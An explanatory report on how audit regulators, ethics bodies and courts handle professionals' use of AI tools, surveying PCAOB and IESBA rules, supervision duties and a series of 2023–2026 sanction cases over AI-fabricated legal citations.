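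The evidence rules are AS 1105, on what counts as audit evidence, and AS 2301, on how auditors respond to the risks they identify. The PCAOB amended both to cover technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to analyse electronic information. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies they first apply to the 2026 accounts. In its explanation, published in the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the PCAOB wrote that the amendments do not address matters specific to artificial intelligence, or how a firm decides that a tool is appropriate.

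Several of the requirements still directly affect the use of AI tools. Under paragraph 50 of AS 2301, an auditor who selects particular items to test should also consider the remaining items and, if there is a reasonable possibility that they contain a material misstatement, test for it. In the invented example, the auditor would have to reach a view on the 917 unflagged contracts and could not assume that the tool had cleared them. The FRC's example places more emphasis on auditors staying alert for signs of trouble while they test the flagged contracts.

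Some firms asked the PCAOB whether it would be sufficient evidence if software checked a whole population and found nothing wrong. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary. In its example, an auditor uses software to match every invoice to a shipment. The auditor may still need to examine some documents from outside the company, such as customers' orders and receipts for payment, because the company produced the records the software compared.

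A company can also alter outside documents before giving them to the auditor. According to the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), auditors must test whether the company has modified such information, or test the controls over how the company receives and keeps it. Using a more accurate language model does not address this risk, because an accurate summary of an altered purchase order would repeat the false information.

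For the most serious risks, the PCAOB requires a test of details, in which the auditor applies a suitable procedure to each selected item. Comparing totals with expectations is not enough. A language model's risk score would not seem to count as a test of details by itself, although the auditor's later examination of the contracts it flagged would. The audit file must also let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did and found. A note that "the AI tool identified no exceptions" would fall well short of this requirement.

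The quality control standard, PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*, applies to the firm as a whole. The SEC approved it in September 2024, and it was first due to take effect in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), but the start date is now 15 December 2026. It requires firms to identify and respond to risks to audit quality. *PCAOB Posts Staff Video on Audit Firm Risk Assessment Processes* (Bramwell, 2025) gives the example of auditing tools that do not work as intended or that staff use incorrectly. A firm that lets staff use a language model without testing it first would struggle to show that it had addressed that risk.

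In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) amended QC 1000, partly to reduce its cost, and the SEC approved the changes on 2 November. Under one amendment, which resembles the FRC's trade-off between safeguards, a firm whose defence against a risk fails can consider its other defences against that risk when deciding whether its system is deficient. Careful human review could therefore make up for a gap in tool approval.

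Under another amendment, a firm now has to look for the same fault in its other audits only if the fault led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. This limit should matter less for AI tools than it might seem, because one faulty tool can affect hundreds of audits in the same way, and a fault that makes it overlook risky contracts could easily leave an auditor with too little evidence.

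None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate for a language model or specifies when a person must check its output. In November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed planned staff guidance on companies' and their auditors' use of "super intelligence", which appears to be the board's term for AI. For other American audits, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

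When the PCAOB amended its evidence rules, it cited inspection findings about technology-assisted analysis in general, not language models. Its inspectors had found auditors who did not properly evaluate information from the company, or did not properly follow up items their software flagged. An auditor could make either mistake with a language model. The FRC said its guidance was not a response to quality problems it had found.

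### Ethics codes and the British draft statement

Auditors must also follow their profession's code of ethics. The main British bodies base their codes on that of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). The IESBA code requires accountants to decide, before using the output of technology, whether that use is appropriate for the purpose. Relevant factors include how heavily the accountant will rely on the output, whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose, and whether the accountant can understand and explain it or has access to an expert who can. A firm considers much the same questions when it approves a tool, but under the code they apply to the individual accountant as well as the firm. The code's principle of objectivity also warns against undue reliance on technology.

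In June 2026 the Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), which represents five British and Irish bodies, published draft case studies on the ethics of AI. In one (CCAB, 2026), an audit team uses an AI platform to audit a retailer's accounts. The platform flags some sales as high risk, but when the retailer's finance chief asks why, the audit manager can only answer that the system identified them as anomalous. The platform has also failed to extract all the data from part of the retailer's systems, and junior auditors have stopped looking for risks that it did not flag.

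CCAB recommends that the team test the flagged sales by hand and explain in plain language why they deserved attention. It also recommends checking that the data are complete and combining the AI's results with traditional testing. Manual testing matters most for the retailer, because once an auditor has examined a sale, the conclusion no longer depends on why the platform flagged it. But testing the flagged sales would not show what is in the missing data, which could hide a worse problem. The FRC's contract tool avoids some of these problems by showing which warning signs it found in each contract.

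The *Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026), published for consultation, applies the ethics code to AI generally. Under the draft, an accountant can delegate a task to an AI agent but remains responsible for the outcome. The draft calls for specific consent before anyone enters client data into an AI tool, and for engagement letters that tell clients how the firm uses AI. It also tells accountants never to take an AI output at face value and always to verify AI-generated data against authoritative sources.

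Read literally, that last instruction conflicts with the FRC's contract example, in which nobody verifies most of the tool's classifications. The FRC's position is more convincing for audits. If auditors had to check all 1,000 classifications by hand, they might as well choose the contracts themselves, and they would probably go back to testing fewer of the risky ones. The instruction makes sense for a fact or figure that goes into the audit file as evidence. CCAB could resolve the conflict in its final version by accepting that, for some uses, a firm may verify the tool by testing it instead of checking every output.

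CCAB produced the draft statement with AI. Its ethics group gave several tools an earlier draft, the ethics code and other professional guidance, then combined and edited the results. Technical specialists from the member bodies then reviewed the text, but at least two misprints remained. The published draft mentions limits on the use of "the took" and warns accountants to make sure that AI agents do not "beach" the principles of professional behaviour.

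## Supervising the people who use the tools

Several people reviewed the CCAB draft statement, but its misprints remained. As many lawyers can work on a court paper, and each may assume that another has looked up the cases. In the machine-tool maker's case, an associate used the language model, but the litigator signed the motion. The litigator answers to the court for it, and the firm and the associate's supervisor may have to answer as well.

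### Signers and their firms

For a few years, US federal courts could not use Rule 11 to sanction a signer's firm. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a trial judge had sanctioned a law firm because one of its partners signed papers alleging forgery without properly investigating the claim. The US Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the rule allowed sanctions only against the individual who signed. Justice Antonin Scalia relied mainly on the rule's wording, which referred to the person who signed. He also thought lawyers would be less inclined to leave the checking to colleagues if they knew the court would hold them personally accountable. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that sanctioning firms would be a stronger deterrent and would encourage them to monitor their lawyers.

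The 1993 amendment to Rule 11 came closer to Marshall's view. A firm is now jointly responsible for a violation by its partner, associate or employee unless there are "exceptional circumstances", which the rule does not define. The drafting committee defended this with ordinary agency law, under which an employer is responsible for what its staff do at work. It also pointed out that an opponent must give 21 days' warning before filing a motion, so the firm has time to withdraw the paper.

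The point about the warning does not apply when a judge acts on their own initiative, as judges often do over fabricated citations. In 1993, the sentence about firms appeared only in the paragraph on opponents' motions. A 2007 rewrite, intended to change only the style, moved it to a general paragraph, so it now seems to cover judges acting on their own as well. A firm may therefore share responsibility for a brief it never had a chance to withdraw.

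### The duty to supervise

A lawyer who signed nothing can still face professional discipline for poor supervision. Rule 5.1 of the American Bar Association's model ethics rules requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to set up measures giving reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows them. Rule 5.3 places similar duties on lawyers who manage or supervise paralegals and other non-lawyers.

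Under either rule, a supervisor is responsible for a junior's own violation only if the supervisor ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. The tax partner in the machine-tool case might have breached Rule 5.1 by giving the associate no guidance on AI, but not simply because the associate made a mistake. The associate also has a duty of competence. Rule 5.2 protects a junior who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty, but whether a Tax Court decision exists is not that kind of question.

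Section 10.36 of Circular 230 puts a comparable duty on whoever has principal authority over a firm's tax practice. That person must take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm has adequate procedures for complying with the circular. If the firm does not identify anyone, the IRS may do so. Discipline requires wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence, together with a pattern or practice of violations by people at the firm. The firm's head of tax would not face discipline over one skimmed memo, but might over several invented citations in a year if the firm had no procedures for AI. According to Current Federal Tax Developments, the IRS stated in its June 2026 alert that it expects those procedures to include staff training, secure handling of data, monitoring of accuracy and vetting of outside tools.

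These duties mostly apply within a single firm. Rule 5.1 covers a firm's own lawyers and anyone a lawyer directly supervises, so it usually doesn't cover co-counsel (lawyers from another firm who share the case). If co-counsel used a chatbot, the court is protected mainly because everyone who signs the brief is responsible for it.

### Whether a model is an assistant

Lawyers often compare AI to a junior who needs supervision, and Rule 5.3 partly supports the comparison. In 2012 the American Bar Association changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", and its comments now cover outside services such as online storage of client files. But the rule still refers to a non-lawyer and to "the person's conduct", so it is hard to apply to AI for the same reason as the "another person" presumption in Circular 230.

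The comparison is a useful reminder to managers that choosing a tool, limiting its uses and training staff are professional duties and not just a job for the IT department, but it is a poor guide to reviewing the output. A partner can reasonably check an associate less closely as the associate improves, but a model does not learn from correction in that way, as Siva pointed out.

Treating a model as an assistant could also lower the standard, because a lawyer who trained and supervised a good paralegal has met Rule 5.3 even if the paralegal makes a mistake. Meeting that rule does not excuse the lawyer who signs a brief. Lori Will (2026), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that lawyers cannot meet their duties of candour and inquiry by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". The court has its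 own version of Rule 11.

It seems better to supervise the person who uses the model and to test the model itself. Section 10.36 already takes this approach by calling for procedures that bind a firm's members, associates and employees. The IRS can therefore expect a firm to vet its tools without deciding whether a tool counts as an assistant.

### Five signatures on one brief

The most detailed judicial account of a chain of responsibility is in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. A lawyer with his own small practice, working with a larger Texas firm, asked ChatGPT to take the role of a judge and write an order rejecting the other side's motion. He then used the authorities it supplied in a brief without checking them or telling his colleagues. Judge Julie Robinson held that all five lawyers who signed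 the brief had violated Rule 11 because none had verified the cases. She publicly admonished them all and set any further sanction according to each lawyer's share of the fault.

| Role | Before filing | When the judge demanded an explanation | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-counsel who used ChatGPT | Checked nothing and told nobody | Apologised, but played down how much of the brief came from AI | $5,000, removal from the case, a report to his state regulators, new procedures at his firm |
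| Lead counsel, who managed the Texas firm | Never looked at the brief | Accepted no fault | $3,000, new procedures at his firm |
| Senior counsel at the Texas firm | Never looked at the brief | Accepted no fault | $3,000 |
| Local counsel, who filed the brief for the out-of-state lawyers | Read it on the day it was due but checked no citations | Accepted fault, and gave up sponsoring outside lawyers for a year | $1,000 |
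| Associate at the Texas firm | Made minor edits | Explained that nobody expected him to review the law | None |

Robinson thought the associate's superiors had put him in an "untenable position" by telling him to make limited edits to the work of a lawyer with 30 years' experience. She still found that he had broken the rule by signing without a reasonable inquiry, and she considered his lack of power only when deciding the sanction.

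Rule 11 requires only one lawyer's signature, so a team of five need not bill the client for looking up the same case five times. Robinson pointed out that the two lawyers who never opened the brief did not have to sign it. A second lawyer who wants to sign could perhaps inspect a colleague's marked copies of the cases instead of repeating the search. Robinson did not have to decide whether that would be enough, because nobody on the team had checked anything.

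### Firm or individual

Two decisions from 2025 divided responsibility in almost opposite ways. *Lacey v. State Farm* was an insurance dispute in the federal court for the Central District of California. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, its co-counsel. Lawyers there used it in a ten-page brief without checking it or asking how he had produced it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist.

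Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, could not confirm two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. Later that day K&L Gates sent a version that removed those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner considered this resubmission perhaps the most serious failure, because the firm had already been warned. He also criticised the Ellis George lawyer for sending colleagues AI research without labelling it. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them but did not penalise any individual lawyer, calling the affair a "collective debacle" and accepting their apologies as sincere. The client was not at fault, but she did not get the documents she was seeking, because Wilner refused to consider her lawyers' briefs.

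In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama penalised three lawyers but not their firm, Butler Snow. A partner had added unverified research from ChatGPT to two motions. Manasco reprimanded him, the colleague who filed the first motion and the leader of their practice group. She also removed all three from the case and referred them to their regulators. She did not penalise two other lawyers, although one was named in the first motion's signature block.

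The difference from the Kansas case may be partly legal. Both of Butler Snow's motions were discovery motions, which concern the exchange of evidence before trial and fall outside Rule 11. A court acting outside Rule 11 generally needs to find something close to bad faith, and a name in a signature block does little to prove that. Legal rules do less to explain why Wilner ordered the firms to pay and Manasco did not, since Wilner also found conduct close to bad faith. The facts explain it better. K&L Gates received a specific warning and responded carelessly, while Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI beforehand and commissioned an independent investigation afterwards.

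### Local counsel and late apologies

Local counsel often see a brief only hours before the deadline. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

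Late delivery is not a dependable defence, though. The local counsel in Kansas also received the brief on the day it was due and accepted the blame, but still had to pay $1,000. In Oregon, a judge sanctioned a local counsel who said he had not written, reviewed, signed or submitted the briefs with false citations. The judge wrote that the job requires more than a bar number and a signature, ComplianceHub.Wiki reports. A local counsel who has no time to check a brief can ask the court for an extension or refuse to sign.

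Accepting responsibility helps because Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter repetition, and a lawyer who has admitted the failure and changed how they work needs less deterrence. Choe-Groves (2026), another judge sitting in Delaware's federal court, declined to sanction a lawyer who appreciated how serious his AI errors were, but warned him against repeating them. A weakness of this approach is that an apology is easy to make once an opponent has found the errors. Wilner dealt with this by considering the deterrence of other lawyers separately, and he thought it required a penalty even though the lawyers in front of him had learned their lesson.

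Blaming a junior does not seem to excuse a supervising lawyer. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, Kearney (2026) considered a senior lawyer who had fired the junior who used AI. The senior lawyer had not checked the brief either, and had local counsel sign and file it. One lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal services charity, and another had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the judge sanctioned one lawyer after separately sanctioning a colleague, and attributed the false citations ultimately to a lack of care and supervision.

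### What a written policy is worth

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American corporate law firm, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge for a filing that contained inaccurate citations and other AI errors, which opposing lawyers had found. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the firm disclosed that it had AI policies, two compulsory training modules and an explicit requirement to verify AI output, but these did not prevent the filing.

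Outsiders cannot see how many errors a firm's policy prevented, so a single failure at a firm with more than 900 lawyers does not show that its policy was useless. If lawyers obey a verification rule 98% of the time, a firm that files 1,000 briefs a year will still file 20 unverified ones. Gordon Rees, another large firm, is a more worrying example. It promised a new citation-checking policy after it cited nonexistent authorities in a 2025 filing, and in early 2026 an opponent in a different case accused it of doing so again.

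An AI policy that lawyers ignore doesn't prevent errors in a brief, but it can still protect the firm. Butler Snow had required written approval and independent verification for AI use since June 2023, according to Legal AI Governance, a case tracker. The firm was not sanctioned, but its policies counted against its lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reported that Judge Manasco cited the firm's repeated warnings as a reason a fine and a reprimand would not be enough.

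The Delaware case before Will ended similarly in November 2026. The lawyer who signed the brief, Richard Rollo, chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger and was leading a pilot of an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used the tool on the brief, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed without verifying the authorities himself. When the other side pointed out invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She excused the firm because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed its training, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. She treated those safeguards as exceptional circumstances.

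A good argument for this result is that a firm has less reason to spend money on training if it must pay however carefully it trains its staff, and holding firms responsible was meant partly to encourage them to monitor their lawyers. But policies and training courses are becoming common, and if they are enough on their own, the exception could soon cover most large firms. The firm had also put Rollo in a leading role on AI, so his failure was arguably partly its own. A stricter test would require evidence that the firm enforced its policy, for example by preventing anyone from filing a brief until a second person had confirmed the citations.

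A simple ban is worth even less. The Texas firm in the Kansas case prohibited AI for court documents, and two of its lawyers argued that this made sanctions against them unnecessary. Robinson disagreed because the ban came with no training, enforcement or verification procedure, and did not apply to co-counsel, who had used ChatGPT. A ban may also make juniors reluctant to admit using a chatbot, which their supervisor needs to know.

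### Records that show reasonable care

Before deciding on sanctions, Will ordered Rollo and his firm to explain in sworn statements what had happened. Her questions are a good guide to the records a supervisor should keep. Rollo had to state who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases the checkers had used, and whether their corrections had reached the final version. The firm had to produce its AI policies from the time and explain how it had communicated them to those involved.

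A supervisor who could answer all this from the file would have:

- a note from everyone who drafted part of the document, including co-counsel, stating which AI tools they used and where the output went;
- the name of the person assigned to check the citations, and the instructions they received;
- the checker's marked and dated copies of the authorities;
- a comparison of the checked draft with the filed version, because late edits can bring in new citations;
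- the policy in force on that date, with proof that the people involved had received it and completed the training;
- the results of the firm's spot checks, and what it did about any violations;
- for any correction, evidence that someone reopened the cases instead of just editing the sentences.

Audit firms already keep much of this under their quality management rules. For a small law or tax practice, the first four items matter most, and they take little time if staff record them while doing the work.

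Spot-check results can also count against a supervisor. Under section 10.36, the head of a tax practice may face discipline after learning of a pattern of violations and, through recklessness or gross incompetence, failing to correct it promptly. A log showing five unverified memos in six months is good evidence of monitoring if the firm then retrained the staff or withdrew the tool. If the firm did nothing, the IRS can use the log to help prove that the head of the practice knew about the problem.

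## How courts judge and punish false citations

A supervisor's records matter most when a judge has found a false citation and wants to know how it got into the brief. The judge must then choose which sanctioning power to use. Some allow punishment for carelessness alone, while others require something close to dishonesty.

### Which power, and how much fault

| Power | Fault needed | What the court can order |
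|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on the opponent's motion | Carelessness | Whatever is enough to deter, including the opponent's legal fees |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | Carelessness in some courts, close to bad faith in others | A payment to the court or a non-monetary order, but no fees for the opponent |
| Inherent power, which federal courts have without any statute | Bad faith or its equivalent | Fines, fees, removal from the case, dismissal |
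| 28 U.S.C. § 1927, a statute on lawyers who prolong a case | Unreasonable and vexatious conduct; some courts accept recklessness, others want bad faith | The extra costs and fees, at the lawyer's expense |
| Appellate Rule 38, on frivolous appeals | No intent needed | The opponent's fees and up to double costs |
| Appellate Rule 46, on lawyers' conduct | Conduct "unbecoming a member of the bar", or breach of a court rule | Fine, reprimand, suspension, disbarment |

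An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. The drafting committee added this period in 1993 because lawyers had been reluctant to drop a doubtful argument in case a judge took that as an admission of wrongdoing. The period is less suited to an invented case, because the opponent may already have spent hours searching for it and can't recover anything for that time under Rule 11 if the lawyer withdraws the filing within the 21 days.

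A judge who acts without a request from the other side does not have to allow the 21 days. The judge instead issues an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. The committee expected judges to issue such orders mainly for conduct similar to contempt of court. In *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003), the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York's federal courts, concluded that the judge must find bad faith before imposing sanctions if the lawyer had no chance to withdraw the filing. Other courts require only carelessness, whoever raises the problem. Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi applied that standard in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* in June 2026, and looked for bad faith only when she used her inherent power to impose sanctions.

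Section 1927 applies only when a lawyer "multiplies the proceedings", as Elrod (2026) explained in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. In that January 2026 decision, the Fifth Circuit overturned an award of about $13,000 in fees against a lawyer who had sued on false allegations, because the falsehood had come to light early. The statute may therefore not cover a single false citation, but it probably covers a lawyer who defends the citation through several more rounds of argument.

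Judges have also made bad faith easier to find. Aycock wrote that relying on AI output without verifying it was enough by itself to show it, although she also looked for further evidence. If every judge took that view, little would separate inherent power from Rule 11. The best argument for her view is that a lawyer who files unread citations after years of publicity about false ones knows the risk and ignores it, but that is recklessness more than dishonesty. The argument also depends on where the citation came from. In *Gharavi v. Google* (2026), a federal court in California refused to sanction a lawyer for citing a nonexistent criminal case. According to the database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, the court attributed the error to reliance on the research service Bloomberg Law and found neither recklessness nor bad faith.

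### *Mata v. Avianca*

*Mata* shows how a judge can find bad faith in a case that began with a careless mistake. Roberto Mata claimed that a serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a brief in response. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. It cited seven nonexistent cases, one of which listed a real Fifth Circuit judge among its supposed judges, as Elrod recalls.

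Avianca's lawyers wrote in March 2023 that they could not find several of the cases, but Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the brief. Judge P. Kevin Castel then ordered them to file copies of the cases. LoDuca got more time by telling the court that he was going on holiday, although Schwartz was the one who was away. The copies they eventually filed were text that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz disclosed ChatGPT's role only in late May.

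Castel raised sanctions on his own initiative, so he had to find bad faith. He distinguished between a poor inquiry, which may be merely careless, and no inquiry at all. He found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the brief without reading any of the cases it cited and by lying about the holiday. By April, Schwartz had good reason to suspect that some of the cases were invented, but he avoided finding out. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 in total and to write to their client and to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented decision. He added that he would have seen the matter quite differently if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

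### Three appeals courts in 2026

Heather Hersh, the lawyer in *Fletcher*, filed a reply brief with 16 false quotations and five other serious misstatements. When the judges asked how she had checked it, she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". They asked again, and she named six research services, two of which were generative AI products. The judges checked the case summaries on the other four and found none of the false quotations. Hersh admitted using AI only when asked directly, and claimed it had only helped her organise arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court fined her $2,500 under Rule 46 and its inherent power, six weeks after her side had won the appeal. Judge Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility.

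The Sixth Circuit imposed much larger fines. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Bush (2026) found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact in three appeals arising from a city fireworks show. The court ordered the lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to supply their authorities and explain how they had checked them. They refused and accused the court of harassment. The court fined each of them $15,000 and ordered them together to pay the other side's full legal fees and double costs. The law firm Dinsmore puts the total above $100,000 in *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*. LawNext points out that the court never expressly found that the lawyers had used AI.

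The court in Bush needed two powers to reach this result. Under Rule 38, an appeal can be frivolous as filed, because no argument could win it, or frivolous as argued, because the lawyer distorted the law or the record. The invented cases made these appeals frivolous as argued, even though real authority might have supported some of the points. But Rule 38 covers only fees and costs, so the court imposed the fines under its inherent power, which required it to find bad faith. It inferred an improper motive partly because the lawyers had tried to force a result that the law did not allow. That inference is fair for two lawyers who refused to explain themselves and whom other courts had already disciplined for a lack of candour. It would be weak against someone who believed the cases were real, because that person would have thought the law allowed the result.

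In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case, Mike Sethi signed an opening brief that cited two nonexistent cases. His colleague William Rounds noticed them while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to correct two "typographical errors", changing "Eduardo v. Garland" to *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay v. Holder" to *Lai v. Holder*. The corrections also changed the volume and page numbers, and the replacement cases did not support the main points the brief cited them for. Rounds told the judges three times at the hearing that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that somebody might have. An unlicensed law graduate had written the brief, and neither lawyer had read the cases.

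The Ninth Circuit fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended both from practice before the court for six months. The court said it suspended them for their repeated lack of candour, not for the false citations themselves. It imposed these sanctions even though their clients had won the appeal seven months earlier. Both lawyers also had to send the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and the judge in every pending case. For two years, everyone who files for their firm must state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used to prepare the document.

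### Losing the whole case

A judge can also dismiss a case over false citations. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), an article on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog, describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), a family dispute over a winery, heard in federal court in Oregon. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months that contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. They gave no explanation and offered only to file a correction if the defendants pursued sanctions. The judge struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the claims.

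The judge fined the lead lawyer $15,500, using the Oregon Court of Appeals' tariff of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation (15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000). A further order for $94,704.38 in costs and fees, of which local counsel had to pay 15%, brought the total to about $110,000, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). A tariff lets a lawyer work out the fine in advance, but the fine doesn't depend on the lawyer's honesty or the harm the errors caused. Under this tariff, Hersh would have owed $16,000 for her quotations alone.

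The dismissal in *Couvrette* is easier to defend than most, because the client may have been involved. The defendants argued that one of the plaintiffs had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. Neither she nor her lead lawyer responded to this claim, and the judge wrote that their silence "speaks volumes", the ABA Journal reported. The plaintiff told a local news site that she planned to appeal.

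In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case in New York, Judge Failla entered judgment against a defendant because of its lawyer's conduct. The lawyer, Steven Feldman, had cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed to eight real cases words they did not contain. Another defendant's lawyer emailed him a list of the errors and gave him a day to tell the court. Feldman falsely replied that he had already done so, and asked the other lawyer to check his new draft. He then filed an ornate apology that included a made-up quotation from *Mata*. A few weeks later he submitted another brief that cited a nonexistent case. Failla concluded that Feldman could not learn from his mistakes.

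This is a severe result for a client. Rule 11 forbids fining a represented client for its lawyer's unfounded legal argument, yet losing the entire case may cost the client far more than a fine. In *Whiting* the court declined to punish the client because it had no evidence that he had taken part. That seems the fairer rule, at least where removing the lawyer would solve the problem.

### What moves the penalty

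Two other cases had milder outcomes. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (2025), also in Oregon, a law firm promptly admitted that a brief contained two invented cases and took steps that satisfied the court, according to NWSidebar. In *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* (2026), a lawyer suing on her own behalf admitted using AI to draft a brief that cited several nonexistent cases. The Tenth Circuit fined her $1,000 and sent its order to her regulator, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports.

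| Case | False material | The lawyers' response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building* | 2 cases | Prompt admission and voluntary remedies | No further penalty |
| *Amarsingh* | Several cases | Admitted AI use | $1,000, referral |
| *Fletcher* | 16 quotations, 5 misstatements | Evasive answers | $2,500 |
| *Lnu* | 2 cases in the opening brief, more errors elsewhere | False explanation, denial of AI use | $2,500 each, six months' suspension |
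| *Whiting* | Over two dozen errors in three appeals | Refused to answer | $15,000 each, full fees, double costs |
| *Couvrette* | 15 cases, 8 quotations | No explanation | $15,500, fees, claims dismissed |
| *Flycatcher* | At least 13 cases, 8 quotations, then more | False assurances, new errors | Judgment against the client |

The number of errors explains only some of the pattern. Hersh's brief contained many more false quotations than the brief in *Lnu*, yet she was not suspended. Candour seems to matter most, and the Fifth and Ninth Circuits both wrote that more candour could have reduced the penalty. Seven cases from different courts are limited evidence, though, and lawyers who confess promptly may also have made fewer mistakes.

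Courts can give more weight to repetition than to candour. In *Withers*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides filed briefs citing invented cases, four on the city's side and two on the plaintiff's. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had used AI without checking its output, and a local lawyer had allowed their signature on the brief without reviewing it. Neither side caught the other's invented cases, and all four lawyers learned of the problem from the judge. All four apologised, and the two who had used AI were open about it.

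Aycock still barred those two from her court for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500, partly because each had filed more than one document with false citations. The larger fine went to Kathryn Williams, who had broken her firm's verification policy and used a research tool she knew was not designed for Mississippi law. The local lawyers each paid $1,000 and had to leave the case. Aycock had already cancelled the trial, and both clients now had 60 days to find new lawyers.

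Courts also consider harm to others. The judges in *Whiting* had to verify every citation themselves, and they mentioned that burden when setting the fines. Courts usually account for an opponent's wasted work through a fee award. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals struck a brief with fabricated quotations, and the lawyers had to pay the other side $8,044.25, according to the Oregon Courts. In *Withers*, the fines went to the court, and neither side had to compensate the other.

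Lawyers often argue that the legal point was right even though the case was invented, but every court discussed here that considered this argument rejected it. Aycock quoted Judge Manasco's remark in *Johnson v. Dunn* that being right was "a stroke of pure luck". Manasco also feared that a lighter penalty would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of the law not to check their citations. That is a good reason to punish the breach even when the legal point is correct, but a correct point may still reduce the harm because it is less likely to mislead the court.

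### Correcting a false citation after filing

Most of these lawyers made their position worse after filing. A lawyer who finds a false citation can do better by taking these steps, ideally within a day or two.

1. Check everything else. If one citation is invented, others may be too, including those in other cases from the same drafter. One of the local lawyers in *Withers* had every citation in her side's filings checked and gave the court a chart of the results, which revealed several more errors. Aycock appreciated this and gave almost no credit for it to the colleague who had written the briefs.

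2. Tell the court and the opponent at once. In *Green Building* a prompt admission seems to have ended the matter. If the opponent has already served a Rule 11 motion, withdrawing the brief within the 21 days also disposes of that motion, though the judge may still act.

3. State exactly what was false. In another of Sethi's appeals, he filed a notice that the brief contained "errors in two of the case citations" and supplied new ones. The Ninth Circuit called this insufficient, because the original brief had told the court that the cases were real, and swapping in other cases did not correct that statement.

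4. Explain how it happened, or admit to not knowing yet. Rounds could truthfully have told the judges that he had not asked whether the drafter used AI. He denied it instead, and they treated the denial as a knowing falsehood.

5. Read every replacement authority, and check the apology as carefully as a brief. In the Oregon Courts' *Witkins v. McGreevy* (2026), the petitioners answered an order about invented cases within a day. Their next document contained more fabrications, and the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed the whole proceeding, as the State of Oregon reported.

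6. Ask to correct the brief, not to rewrite it. In *Williams v. Honl* the lawyers offered an amended brief that appeared to be substantially new. The court refused it, because the other side had already answered the first one and would have had to start again.

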